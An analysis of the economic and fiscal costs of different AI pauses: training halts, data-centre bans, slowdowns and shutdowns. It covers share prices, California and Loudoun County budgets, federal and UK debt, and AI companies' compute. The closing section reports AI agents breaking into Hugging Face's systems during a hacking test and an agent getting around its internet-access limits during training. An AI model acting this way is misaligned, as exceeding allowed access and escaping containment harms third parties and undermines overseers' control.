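Many cautious savers are exposed to AI because they hold funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies weighted by market value. At the end of 2025, the ten largest companies made up around 40% of the index. Most of them, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, were building AI systems or selling the hardware they run on.

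Other companies' profits also depend on the AI boom. Goldman Sachs's chief US equity strategist estimates that AI-related investment drives about half of the growth in profits across the S&P 500, according to Forbes BiH's *Pravi razlog zbog kojeg Trump snažno gura razvoj umjetne inteligencije*. Much of that profit comes from selling chips, electrical equipment and other supplies for data centres. A ban on building data centres would immediately stop many of these sales, while a halt to frontier training would threaten them only indirectly.

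### Bivens's calculation

Bivens starts from the price/earnings ratio, which is the price investors pay for each dollar of a company's annual profits. When he made the calculation, the ratio for the whole US market was about 40, higher than at any time except the internet bubble around 2000. He asks what would happen if it fell to 30, slightly above its average for 1989 to 2019:

1. A fall from 40 to 30 would reduce share prices by a quarter if profits did not change.
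2. Households own about $40 trillion of shares, so they would lose about $10 trillion.
3. At two cents per dollar, they would spend about $200 billion less a year.
4. US GDP is about $31 trillion, so this would be a loss of about 0.65% of GDP.

The result depends on the two-cent figure, for which Bivens cites no study. At three cents, the loss would be $300 billion, or almost 1% of GDP.

He also assumes that the ratio falls only because prices fall. It could also fall because profits rise, in which case households would lose nothing. 樊 (2026), summarizing the Federal Reserve's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* in *美联储重磅报告*, writes that higher expected profits had reduced the ratio of prices to forecast earnings over the past year, though it was still high by historical standards.

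Bivens expects less damage than in the financial crisis of 2008. The loss of wealth would be about half as large relative to the economy, and half of the loss in that crisis was in housing, where each dollar lost reduces spending at least twice as much as a dollar lost in shares. He therefore doubts that the fall in share prices would cause a recession on its own.

### Fitch's recession scenario

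In September 2026, the credit-rating agency Fitch published a gloomier scenario in which US share prices fall by about 35% over six months, close to the average fall in earlier major financial shocks, and the economy goes into recession. GDP would shrink by about 1.5% in the following year. According to Forbes BiH, this is not Fitch's central forecast.

The larger fall in prices explains part of the difference from Bivens's result, but his method still gives a much smaller loss when applied to a 35% fall.

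| Estimate | Fall in share prices | Loss to households | Effect on the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bivens | 25% | $10 trillion | Spending falls by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP |
| Bivens's method with Fitch's price fall | 35% | $14 trillion | Spending falls by $280 billion, or 0.9% of GDP |
| Fitch | 35% | Not stated | GDP shrinks by about 1.5% in the next year |

If the economy would otherwise have grown by 2%, a contraction of 1.5% leaves GDP about 3.5% lower than expected. The wealth effect would account for only about a quarter of that shortfall.

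A complete stop to AI investment would reduce GDP by roughly another 1.2% to 1.7%, counting both existing American production and its expected growth. Together with the wealth effect, that comes to between 2.1% and 2.6%. The remaining 1% or so of Fitch's result would have to come from tighter credit, laid-off workers cutting their own spending, or other weaknesses in the economy. This division is rough, but it suggests that a recession of that size requires much more than a fall in share prices.

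Bivens holds profits constant, although AI investment supports much of their growth. If profits fell by 10% while the price/earnings ratio dropped from 40 to 30, share prices would fall by about a third, close to Fitch's 35%. A ban on data-centre construction is more likely to cause both falls than a short halt to training, because it would cut suppliers' sales directly.

### How debt could make the losses worse

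Shareholders bore most of the losses when the internet bubble burst in 2000 and 2001. In 2008, borrowers could not repay loans secured on houses that were losing value, and the losses spread from lender to lender. Bivens thinks AI resembles the internet bubble because, when he looked at the national figures, companies were still paying for most of their investment out of profits.

His reassurance is now weaker. By October 2026, companies had issued $680 billion of debt that year for data centres and other advanced computing, about five times as much as in the whole of 2023. CNA's *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026) reports these figures from the *Financial Stability Report* and adds that such borrowing was nearly a third of all new investment-grade debt from non-financial companies, up from less than 6% three years earlier.

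Some of the borrowing does not appear as debt in technology companies' accounts. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, describes the arrangement in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*. A separate company borrows from private credit funds and other institutional investors to build a data centre. A large technology company usually takes a minority stake in it and signs a long lease, and the rent pays the interest. The technology company has in effect borrowed to build the data centre, but most of the debt formally belongs to the separate company.

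Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports Federal Reserve figures for seven large technology companies in the second quarter of 2026. The companies had less than $1 trillion of ordinary debt, but more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments and almost $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) reports that these obligations have grown faster than the companies' debt. The $3 trillion total is the maximum face value of the obligations, not a forecast of losses, and much of it would fall due only over many years.

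If building data centres were banned, many of the buildings covered by those future leases might never be finished. Depending on the contracts, the technology companies might not have to pay rent, while the developers would still owe money on half-finished sites. If training were halted instead, the data centres would still open and the rent would be due, but a tenant that had planned to use its chips for training might struggle to pay.

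### The Federal Reserve's warnings

At the Federal Reserve's meeting on 27 and 28 October 2026, almost all policymakers discussed the risk that AI investment would disappoint investors. Most noted that much of the new debt had come through "complex and opaque financing structures", according to minutes quoted in The Business Times' *Federal Reserve policymakers concerned about financial system risks, minutes show*. Exame's *Fed endurece tom sobre impacto da IA na estabilidade financeira dos EUA* (2026) reports that only a few had thought opaque financing worth monitoring in January.

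The Federal Reserve's staff were more measured. They thought the financial system's current weaknesses could amplify shocks "somewhat more than usual", but saw the strong finances of banks and households as an important buffer. Household debt is low relative to GDP, and most homeowners have a lot of equity in their homes, so few families would have to sell their homes or stop spending if their shares fell. This supports Bivens's use of a modest wealth effect.

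Market contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November cited AI more often than any other risk. The share who cited it rose from 50% in the spring to 87%, but only 23 people answered, so 87% was about 20 people. Some of them were worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks rather than share prices. The figures on lending are firmer evidence. The largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology companies, data-centre developers, their financing vehicles and electricity suppliers.

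In a speech on 16 November, Barr described how a fall in share prices could cause further falls. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions, borrow heavily to buy shares and other assets. When prices fall, their lenders ask for more security, and the funds may have to sell assets to provide it, which pushes prices down further. Barr was less worried about direct losses on AI debt, because he thought the debt behind the boom was still limited, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. He also said the boom might continue.

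All these officials were considering what would happen if AI earned less than investors hoped, and none was estimating the cost of a pause. Their warnings apply to a pause only to the extent that it would disappoint investors in the same way. A long halt to frontier training probably would, but investors might disregard a halt of a few months.

### Would most voters notice?

Because so few people own most of the shares, a fall in share prices could have a large economic effect but matter to few voters. If the wealthiest tenth of households bore nine-tenths of a $10 trillion loss, they would lose nearly $700,000 each on average. The other 90% would lose less than $10,000 each, mostly in retirement accounts that they may not touch for decades.

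But people who own no shares could still lose their jobs if share prices fell. The wealthy spend in restaurants, hotels and shops, where many workers have few savings. In January several Federal Reserve officials cited strong sales to richer customers and weak sales to poorer ones, so businesses were already relying on the customers with the most to lose from a fall in share prices. If employment fell in proportion to Bivens's figure of 0.65% of GDP, about a million people would lose their jobs. Companies usually cut jobs more slowly than output, so the early losses would probably be smaller.

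The objection is therefore right about investment losses but leaves out the effect on employment. The job losses would come months after share prices fell, and voters might not connect them with a pause. Politicians may react sooner. In November 2026, a reporter asked Trump whether the stock market had influenced his campaign to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive. He answered "Probably so", but said the long term mattered more (Romm, Ember and Smith, *Jensen Huang's return shows the lengths Trump will go*).

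### A fall that might happen anyway

A pause is also not responsible for losses that investors would have suffered anyway. Bivens's calculation describes an expensive market returning to a more normal price, which could happen if AI companies earned too little or investors lost confidence. In November 2026, the main indexes fell because Nvidia's chief executive resigned.

Suppose that, even without a pause, there is a 40% chance that households will lose $10 trillion over the next few years. The expected loss is then $4 trillion. A pause that made the fall certain would add $6 trillion to the expected loss, which would reduce expected spending by $120 billion a year, compared with $200 billion for the full $10 trillion. The 40% is only an illustration, since nobody can reliably predict a crash, but the higher the chance of a crash without a pause, the less of the loss is due to the pause.

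If shares are overvalued and companies keep borrowing, a fall in share prices in two years' time could do more damage than one now, so an early pause might prevent some of the eventual loss. But if AI profits do arrive, today's prices may be justified, and a long halt to training would cost households wealth they would otherwise have kept.

Share prices are a poor measure of what the public would lose. Bivens points out that AI could greatly raise productivity without making its developers very profitable. For example, competition might keep AI prices low, so that customers received most of the benefit. Shares would then fall even though the technology had succeeded.

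None of this would help a government much on the day markets fell. Voters would see the pause and the losses together, but not the crash that might have happened without the pause. A government that imposed a pause would risk blame for the whole $10 trillion loss, including any part shareholders would have lost anyway.

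## How public budgets rely on AI

Falling AI share prices would reduce tax receipts as well as household spending, and some governments would lose revenue much sooner than others. California already collects tax on gains from AI shares, and Loudoun County in Virginia taxes the equipment in its data centres. The US government owns part of the chip maker Intel and takes a share of some chip sales to China, though these sums are far smaller than what the Gulf states' investment funds have put into AI. Britain and the US federal government have also included future growth from AI in their budget forecasts, and a pause might prevent some of that growth.

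### California's income tax

California's budget depends on the stock market, according to *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) from the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's nonpartisan budget adviser. Over the last three fiscal years, income tax collections grew at twice their historical rate, mostly because people with high incomes made investment gains or received company shares as pay. Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025) reports that the richest 1% of Californians pay nearly half of the state's income tax.

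Employees who receive shares as pay owe tax on what the shares are worth at the time. If prices fall by a quarter, this part of their taxable income also falls by a quarter. Capital gains fall by more, because investors pay tax only on their profit when they sell. Someone who bought a share for $60 and sells it for $100 has a taxable gain of $40. If the price falls by a quarter, to $75, the gain is $15, a drop of more than 60%. Investors may also put off selling, which delays the tax.

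California does not record tax from AI separately. In November 2025 the state analyst's office estimated the boost from technology shares at about $11 billion, Bloomberg Government reports. That is about 5% of a year's spending from the general fund, the state's main account. In January 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom's administration raised its revenue forecast for three fiscal years by $42 billion, to almost $30 billion above the office's forecast, according to the summary on YubaNet. In *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026), the analyst's office objected that Newsom had left out the risk of a stock-market fall.

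Newsom's June budget used money from the AI boom to delay large cuts to health services, especially for undocumented immigrants (CalMatters, *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, 2026). The cuts will take effect in 2027 unless his successor, Xavier Becerra, finds new money.

Even with the boom, California faces a deficit for the fifth year in a row. According to Riquelmy, in *California advised to watch for stock market bust when budgeting*, the analyst's office in November 2026 expected $11 billion more revenue than it had first estimated, but also about $13 billion of required spending. That leaves a deficit of $2 billion in 2027-28. The state constitution ties school funding to revenue, so the state cannot use all of a windfall to reduce its deficit.

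The analyst's office also estimated that if share prices peaked at the end of 2026 and crashed during 2027, the deficit would be about $35 billion a year for three years from 2028-29, compared with $15 billion to almost $20 billion a year in the main forecast. The increase would be larger relative to a continuing boom, because the main forecast already allows for some weakness in the market.

California would struggle to cover such a loss. It already owes $30 billion that it borrowed to balance earlier budgets, and its reserves would cover only a fraction of the shortfalls, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California’s budget outlook has improved, but state remains vulnerable to market downturn* (2026). To close a gap of just $15 billion, the state would have to cancel essentially every expansion of services since 2019-20 or impose a new tax larger than its existing one on top earners.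 Voters have since doubled the limit on the state's reserve to 20% of general tax revenue, but the state would need several good years to fill it.

California has been through such a reversal before. CalMatters (2025) reports that the state's record surplus of $97.5 billion in 2022 was followed by an estimated deficit of $56 billion over the next two fiscal years. The federal government can borrow to cover such a deficit, but California must pass a balanced budget.

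A pause would cause these losses only if it lowered share prices. A long halt to frontier training probably would, and it could also reduce tax that California has yet to collect. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, were planning in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, Anthropic in November and OpenAI in 2027. Employees and early investors would owe tax when they received or sold shares, and they would owe less if a halt had lowered the price. A ban on building data centres would hurt the state mainly through companies such as Nvidia, which is based in Santa Clara and pays its staff partly in shares.

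### Property tax in Loudoun County

Loudoun County, near Washington, has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The county taxes the servers every year as well as the buildings. Its rate for equipment is $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, compared with $0.805 for land and buildings, the Blue Ridge Leader reports. Servers assessed at $1 billion therefore bring in $41.5 million a year, while houses of the same value bring in about $8 million.

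Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) reports that data centres make up 71% of Loudoun County's business property and warns of "extreme imbalances" in the tax base. In *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners*, Bader writes that data centres supply almost half of the county's property tax revenue. He argues that this helps the county keep homeowners' taxes below those of its neighbours, because data centres use few public services. In its latest budget, the county cut the tax on vehicles and added 234 staff positions.

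In 2023 the county's board created a fund to protect the county from swings in data-centre revenue, and the proposed budget for fiscal year 2026 included $47.7 million for it, according to the Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. That equals a year's tax on only about $1.1 billion of servers.

Loudoun would lose little from a training halt as long as its data centres stayed open for inference, because the tax doesn't depend on what the servers are used for. A ban on building data centres would stop revenue growth at once. Existing revenue would then fall over several years, because servers lose assessed value as they age. It would fall faster under Senator Sanders's bill, which also covers upgrades. A shutdown of AI services would reduce revenue the most, since idle servers might be worth very little.

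### What Virginia gives up

Loudoun's revenue comes partly at Virginia's expense, because the state exempts data-centre equipment from sales tax. The state expected the exemption to cost $1.54 million a year. By fiscal 2025 the cost had reached about $1.6 billion, according to the Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*, which calls for repealing the exemption.

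SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia* reports that the state Senate has proposed repealing Virginia's tax exemption for data centres to recover $1.9 billion, and that the dispute delayed the state's two-year budget. Buddy Rizer, Loudoun's head of economic development, credits the exemption with much of the more than $200 billion that data-centre companies have invested in the state. If he is right, repeal would raise less than $1.9 billion, because companies would put some of their servers outside Virginia.

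A ban on building data centres would sharply reduce the cost of the exemption, but it would not give Virginia more money to spend, because the state would collect no tax on servers that companies don't buy. Virginia would lose income tax from construction workers. The county therefore has much more to lose from a ban than the state does.

### The US stake in Intel and payments for chip exports

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares in Intel, about 10% of the company, for $8.9 billion. It paid with grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. Each $10 change in Intel's share price changes the stake's value by $4.3 billion. The government would receive or lose money only when it sold, and even losing the full purchase price would add less than 0.03% to the federal debt. At the time of the deal, Intel earned most of its revenue from processors for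 personal computers and ordinary servers, so a halt to frontier training would threaten Intel less than it would threaten Nvidia.

The payments for chip exports began the same month, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the administration imposed a tariff on the chips when they enter the United States from Taiwan on their way to China.

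If companies sold $10 billion of these chips in a year, the government would collect $2.5 billion, about 0.05% of its revenue. Early sales were far smaller. In the three months to October 2025, Nvidia sold about $50 million of the H20, its permitted China chip, and a 15% share of that is $7.5 million. A training halt that included China might end the payments, but the federal budget would hardly change.

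### What US forecasters assume about AI

The Congressional Budget Office (2026), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, expects generative AI to raise productivity, but it also expects an ageing population and lower immigration to slow workforce growth and offset much of the gain. The office puts the AI effect at 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank. The office expects the economy to grow by 1.8% a year, while the Trump administration expects 3.0%.

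Federal debt is nearly $31 trillion, or 100% of GDP. The Congressional Budget Office expects it to reach $56 trillion, or 120% of GDP, by 2036 (Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook*, 2026). Those figures imply a GDP of about $46.7 trillion that year, which the calculation below uses to estimate how much the budget would benefit from faster growth. It assumes that the government keeps collecting 17.5% of GDP in tax, roughly its current share, and that its spending and interest rates do not change.

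| Change in annual growth, 2027–2036 | Change in GDP by 2036 | Change in tax over ten years | Debt in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points lower | −1% | −$0.4 trillion | 122% of GDP |
| As the budget office forecasts | None | None | 120% of GDP |
| 0.1 points higher | +1% | +$0.4 trillion | 118% of GDP |
| 0.5 points higher | +5% | +$2 trillion | 110% of GDP |
| 1.2 points higher, as the administration expects | +12% | +$5 trillion | 97% of GDP |

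If a pause removed all the AI growth in the official US forecast, debt in 2036 would be modestly higher, by about two percentage points of GDP. The Congressional Budget Office's *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy* estimates that changes in trade policy up to July 2026 added $0.9 trillion to projected deficits for 2027 to 2036. That is more than twice the tax lost in the first row. A pause would be unlikely to remove all the AI growth, because companies could keep adopting existing models under a training halt or a construction ban.

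### Britain's forecast and its £15 billion margin

The UK's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, is more optimistic about AI. Its October 2026 *Economic and fiscal outlook* forecasts that AI will add 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth by the medium term. That is close to a fifth of the 1.1% productivity growth the office expects in 2031, though it calls the size and timing of the effect highly uncertain.

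The office also estimates that if productivity growth were 0.5 percentage points a year higher than forecast, annual borrowing would be about £50 billion lower by 2030-31, and if growth were 0.5 points lower, borrowing would be about £40 billion higher. Each 0.1 points therefore changes annual borrowing by roughly £8 billion to £10 billion by then, so growth 0.2 points a year lower than forecast would add about £16 billion.

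The Office for Budget Responsibility expects the AI effect to build up gradually. If it rises evenly from zero to 0.2 percentage points, the loss would be closer to £8 billion, or about half of the government's £15 billion fiscal headroom. The £16 billion estimate, which would use up all the headroom, is too high because it ignores this gradual build-up. A training halt would probably cost even less, because many businesses could still gain from models that already exist. Only 30% of British businesses used AI in September 2026, up from 15% two years earlier.

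It is unclear whether AI has raised British productivity yet. Output per worker has recently grown quickly in information technology and professional services, which could be because AI is helping. But it has also accelerated in hotels and restaurants, where AI has probably had less effect so far.

### Can growth from AI solve the debt problem?

Bessent hopes that growth from AI can repair the public finances, and this hope has some basis in arithmetic. If growth rose to 3.0% for ten years while interest rates and spending stayed the same, debt would stop rising relative to GDP. The Tony Blair Institute is similarly hopeful about Britain.

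Official forecasters expect far less. For AI alone to produce the administration's growth rate, its effect would have to be about 13 times what the budget office forecasts. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2025 that AI would reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over ten years, which is less than 2% of the $24.4 trillion in deficits that the budget office projects for the decade.

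Higher interest rates could cancel much of the budget benefit of AI-driven growth. When debt equals 100% of GDP, an extra percentage point of growth reduces the debt-to-GDP ratio by about one point a year, and an extra percentage point of interest raises it by the same amount. If AI raised both by one point, the government would gain only the extra tax from a larger economy. Interest rates might rise because companies borrow heavily to build data centres, or because investors who expect high returns from AI demand higher yields on government bonds. In Britain, rates one point higher would add £16 billion to annual borrowing in the medium term, about as much as 0.16 points of extra productivity growth would save.

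Governments could also lose tax revenue if AI replaced workers, because they generally tax wages more heavily than profits. A single American's $80,000 salary brings in about $21,000 in federal tax, of which roughly $9,000 is income tax and $12,000 is payroll taxes that fund pensions and health care for older people. If an employer replaced the worker with software and kept the whole saving as profit, corporate tax would be about $18,000 at the 21% rate, or about $4,000 at the 4.9% rate that Gardner calculated for four large technology companies. The government would recover the difference if the worker found an equally well-paid job, and it might collect some tax from shareholders.

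These losses could be large, judging by the Office for Budget Responsibility's figures. In one of its scenarios, unemployment peaks at around 7% and borrowing is £20 billion a year higher on average. The extra borrowing would cancel the gain from 0.2 percentage points of additional productivity growth. The scenario is not about AI, but unemployment caused by AI would hurt the budget in much the same way.

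Government spending is likely to grow. The American Enterprise Institute reports that the main US retirement fund will run out of reserves in 2032. Spending on public pensions and health care for older Americans already exceeds the payroll taxes and premiums that support them by 2.7% of GDP, and the gap will average 5.2% between 2047 and 2056. Faster economic growth would reduce that gap by less than might be expected, because the US government links new pensions to average wages. In Britain, defence, health care and an ageing population put similar pressure on the budget. The Office for Budget Responsibility found that in nearly all its long-term scenarios, debt would become unsustainable within a couple of decades unless the government acted.

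AI could make government debt easier to manage, but it is unlikely to solve the problem without tax rises or spending cuts. California has collected tax revenue from the AI boom for three years and still spends more than it takes in. Under a pause, the US and British governments would lose some help with their debts, but they would probably face painful budget decisions anyway.

### Who would lose money first

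California would be the first to lose money from a long halt to frontier training, probably within a year or two of a fall in share prices. A ban on building data centres would hurt Loudoun County more than a training halt would, though its losses would come more slowly than California's.

| Government | Long halt to frontier training | Ban on building data centres |
|---|---|---|
| California | Less income tax soon after share prices fall | Similar, with larger losses from chip companies |
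| Loudoun County | Little change while inference continues | No further growth, then a gradual decline |
| US federal government | Less tax on share gains, and some loss of future growth | Similar, partly offset at first by fewer investment write-offs |
| United Kingdom | Mostly a loss of future growth | Mostly a loss of planned investment |

The federal government also taxes investment gains and share-based pay, so it would lose some revenue soon after a market fall. It has a wider range of taxes than California and can borrow to cover the gap, but borrowing might be expensive. Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist, told the Los Angeles Times that because US finances are already strained, long-term interest rates might not drop sharply in a crisis. The government would then have less room to rescue lenders or fight a recession than it had in 2008.

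Britain collects little tax that depends directly on AI investment, though it would also lose revenue if share prices fell. Capital gains tax should raise £26 billion in 2026-27, about 2% of public revenue. The Office for Budget Responsibility expects it to raise £41 billion by 2031-32, largely because it assumes share prices will rise. Most of that money does not come from AI companies.

An AI pause could affect British budget decisions almost at once. The government's main budget rule requires a surplus on day-to-day spending in 2029-30, and the Office for Budget Responsibility's forecast determines whether the government's plans meet the rule. If the office responded to a pause by removing some of the expected AI growth from its forecast, the chancellor might have to raise taxes or cut spending plans at the next budget, years before the growth was due. The United States has no comparable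 rule, so a lower growth forecast would not force Congress to act.

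## What different kinds of pause would cost

A halt to frontier training would leave AI companies with products to sell and chips to run them on, while a shutdown of AI services would immediately end most of their revenue. Slowdowns and limits on data centres would cost something in between. The cost of each measure also depends on what investors come to expect. The cost over decades depends on how much growth better AI would have brought, which economists forecast at anywhere from almost nothing to more than a percentage point a year.

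### How AI companies divide their compute

Leading AI companies use half of their compute or less to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving users and developing models, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Anthropic used more of its compute for development than for serving users. Epoch AI derived its 2025 figures from press reports, while the 2026 figures come from Anthropic's share-sale prospectus, as analysed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

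| Company and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion (66%) | At most $2.4 billion (27%) for paying customers and $0.6 billion (7%) for free users |

Only a small part of development spending goes to the training runs that produce finished models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that part at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. A ban on large training runs alone would therefore leave most development compute available for smaller experiments,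 although many of those would be pointless if no large run could follow.

Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If between half and two-thirds of that went to development, halting all of their development would free less than a third of the world's AI compute. The rest was running models for users or doing other companies' work.

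### A training halt under the draft treaty

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would freeze frontier models almost completely. The largest new training run it permits, 10^24 FLOP, would cost roughly $1 million to $6 million under Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip speeds and rental prices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts a current frontier run at about $500 million and the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. Companies could train older models further, but only up to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new ones. The treaty would allow exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, and leave research on specialised applications unrestricted.

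AI services would continue, and for a while the companies might earn more from them. Anthropic says customers want more computing power than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, it earned almost $7 in revenue for each dollar it spent serving paying customers, so it could profitably move some chips from research to customers. Its operating loss in those six months was $693 million, far less than it spent on compute for development.

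That advantage would fade. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the treaty's limit and had published many of them for anyone to run. If nobody could build a better model, companies would compete mainly on price. Customers would benefit, but Anthropic has ordered compute on the assumption of much higher revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annualized revenue in spring 2026. Some of its agreements are conditional, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), so it might not have to pay the full amount.

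Chip makers would be worse off. The treaty would let them keep producing AI chips but ban research on faster ones, ending the regular new generations that persuade customers to upgrade. The US and China could also limit annual production to replacements and a modest expansion. Suppose a developer has 100 chips, expects 20 of them to wear out this year, and plans to have 400 by the end of the year. It would normally buy 320 chips, but only 20 if it were limited to replacements. That growth is realistic, since OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. Such a limit would therefore stop most construction of AI data centres, although existing ones would stay open.

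### Why investment could fall without a limit on chips

A halt to training alone, with no restrictions on chip production, could still reduce investment because investors are paying for future models. In October 2026, press reports valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). That is 33 to 43 times its annualized spring revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the company's central business plan is to have its AI systems help build their successors, and that it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails.

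A simplified example shows how much of a share price can depend on such expectations. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year and investors want a return of 10%. If they expect its profits to stay flat, the company is worth $100 billion. If they expect profits to grow by 7% a year forever, it is worth $10 billion divided by the difference between 10% and 7%, or about $333 billion. A halt that removed the expected growth would cut the company's value by 70%, even if it still earned $10 billion a year.

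A company that has lost most of its market value cannot easily raise money for data centres. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says companies may sharply reduce their investment in larger models if revenue disappoints. A long halt could have the same effect. But demand for existing models was still growing fast. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. Some of that growth came from better models, and nobody knows how much would have happened without them.

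A short halt would do less damage. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so most of the equipment it ordered during a six-month halt would arrive after the halt ended.

### A slowdown

The compute used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year. A government could halve the pace by limiting that growth to about 2.2-fold a year, so that compute would take two years to grow as much as it now does in one. AI services and revenue would continue to grow, and investors could still expect better models, though later. Share prices should therefore fall less than under a long halt.

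Companies would still order equipment more slowly than they had planned, which would reduce AI's contribution to economic growth. Advance notice would reduce waste, since a company with 18 months' warning could order fewer chips instead of buying some that would sit idle.

A company that slows down alone also loses customers to its rivals. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has therefore ruled out slowing on its own, although its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. If a government slowed every developer equally, none would lose customers to the others, and the cost to each would be smaller.

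### A limit on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 data-centre measures in ten states. They chose restrictions, or rejected proposals that favoured construction, in nearly all of them, according to Invesco's *What a slower AI buildout may mean for markets* (2026). Share prices rose at first, but two days after the vote the S&P 500 fell 4.4%. Nvidia lost more than 9%, AMD more than 17%, and an index of chip companies about 12%.

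If all the shares that American households own fell by 4.4%, they would lose about $1.8 trillion. Bivens assumes that households spend two cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose, which would reduce their spending by about $35 billion a year, or 0.1% of GDP, if prices did not recover. A national ban would probably cause a larger fall than these scattered local limits. But a single day's trading is weak evidence of what investors would conclude after a few months.

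A ban on new data centres would affect AI services in almost the opposite way to a training halt. Compute would become scarcer while demand kept rising, so prices would go up and developers would have to choose between training models and serving customers. Some would probably train less, because customers bring in money immediately. Cloud companies that already own data centres would benefit from the shortage, while chip makers and builders would lose sales at once.

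Invesco, an asset manager, thinks fears of a widespread moratorium are overstated. It argues that restrictions could lengthen the AI investment boom by discouraging wasteful spending and relieving pressure on interest rates, and that projects could move to more welcoming states or to federal land. Invesco has an interest in keeping its clients invested, and its argument depends on companies being able to build elsewhere. Under Senator Sanders's national ban, they could not get around the restrictions by moving to another state.

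### A shutdown of AI services

A shutdown would end the revenue of companies that sell access to AI models. Anthropic was earning about $46 billion a year in spring 2026, and Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual revenue was close to $70 billion. Their combined revenue equals about 0.4% of US GDP, though many of their customers are abroad. Customers would lose more than this, because businesses buy AI services only when they expect to gain more than they pay. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic alone, and those that have reorganised their work around its models would need time to change back.

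A shutdown would leave data centre owners with buildings and chips that earned nothing, and they would struggle to repay their debts. It is the only one of the four measures that would fully damage both existing operations and future growth.

A training halt could lead to a partial shutdown. The draft treaty requires operators to switch off chips unless inspectors can establish that the chips are not training a forbidden model. Current chips lack secure ways to report what they are doing, so at first a data centre would have to close unless it had inspectors permanently on site. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that engineers could fit suitable monitoring devices to existing chips within one or two years, if authorities already knew where the chips were.

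A halt may also cost more the longer governments wait. If companies train a model that can itself do dangerous AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Barnett adds that governments might never be able to prove to each other that they had deleted every copy of such a model. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not seem capable enough to cause this problem. That judgment is less certain now that Anthropic's business plan relies on models helping to build their successors.

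### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

Both companies paused some of their own training in 2026 for safety reasons, without a government order. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and software rewards it for success. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), this pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

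Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks, as it announced at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). According to The Indian Express, Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. The pause covered training, evaluation and the use of software tools by its most capable models. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

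None of this visibly reduced revenue or investment. Reports put OpenAI's annual revenue at more than $40 billion in mid-August and close to $70 billion in late September, though the second figure is uncertain. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but he gives no cause and expects it to recover. The slowdown followed an exceptional second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue of $11.6 billion was more than twice its total for 2025. In late October, Anthropic was still planning a share sale that could raise up to $100 billion.

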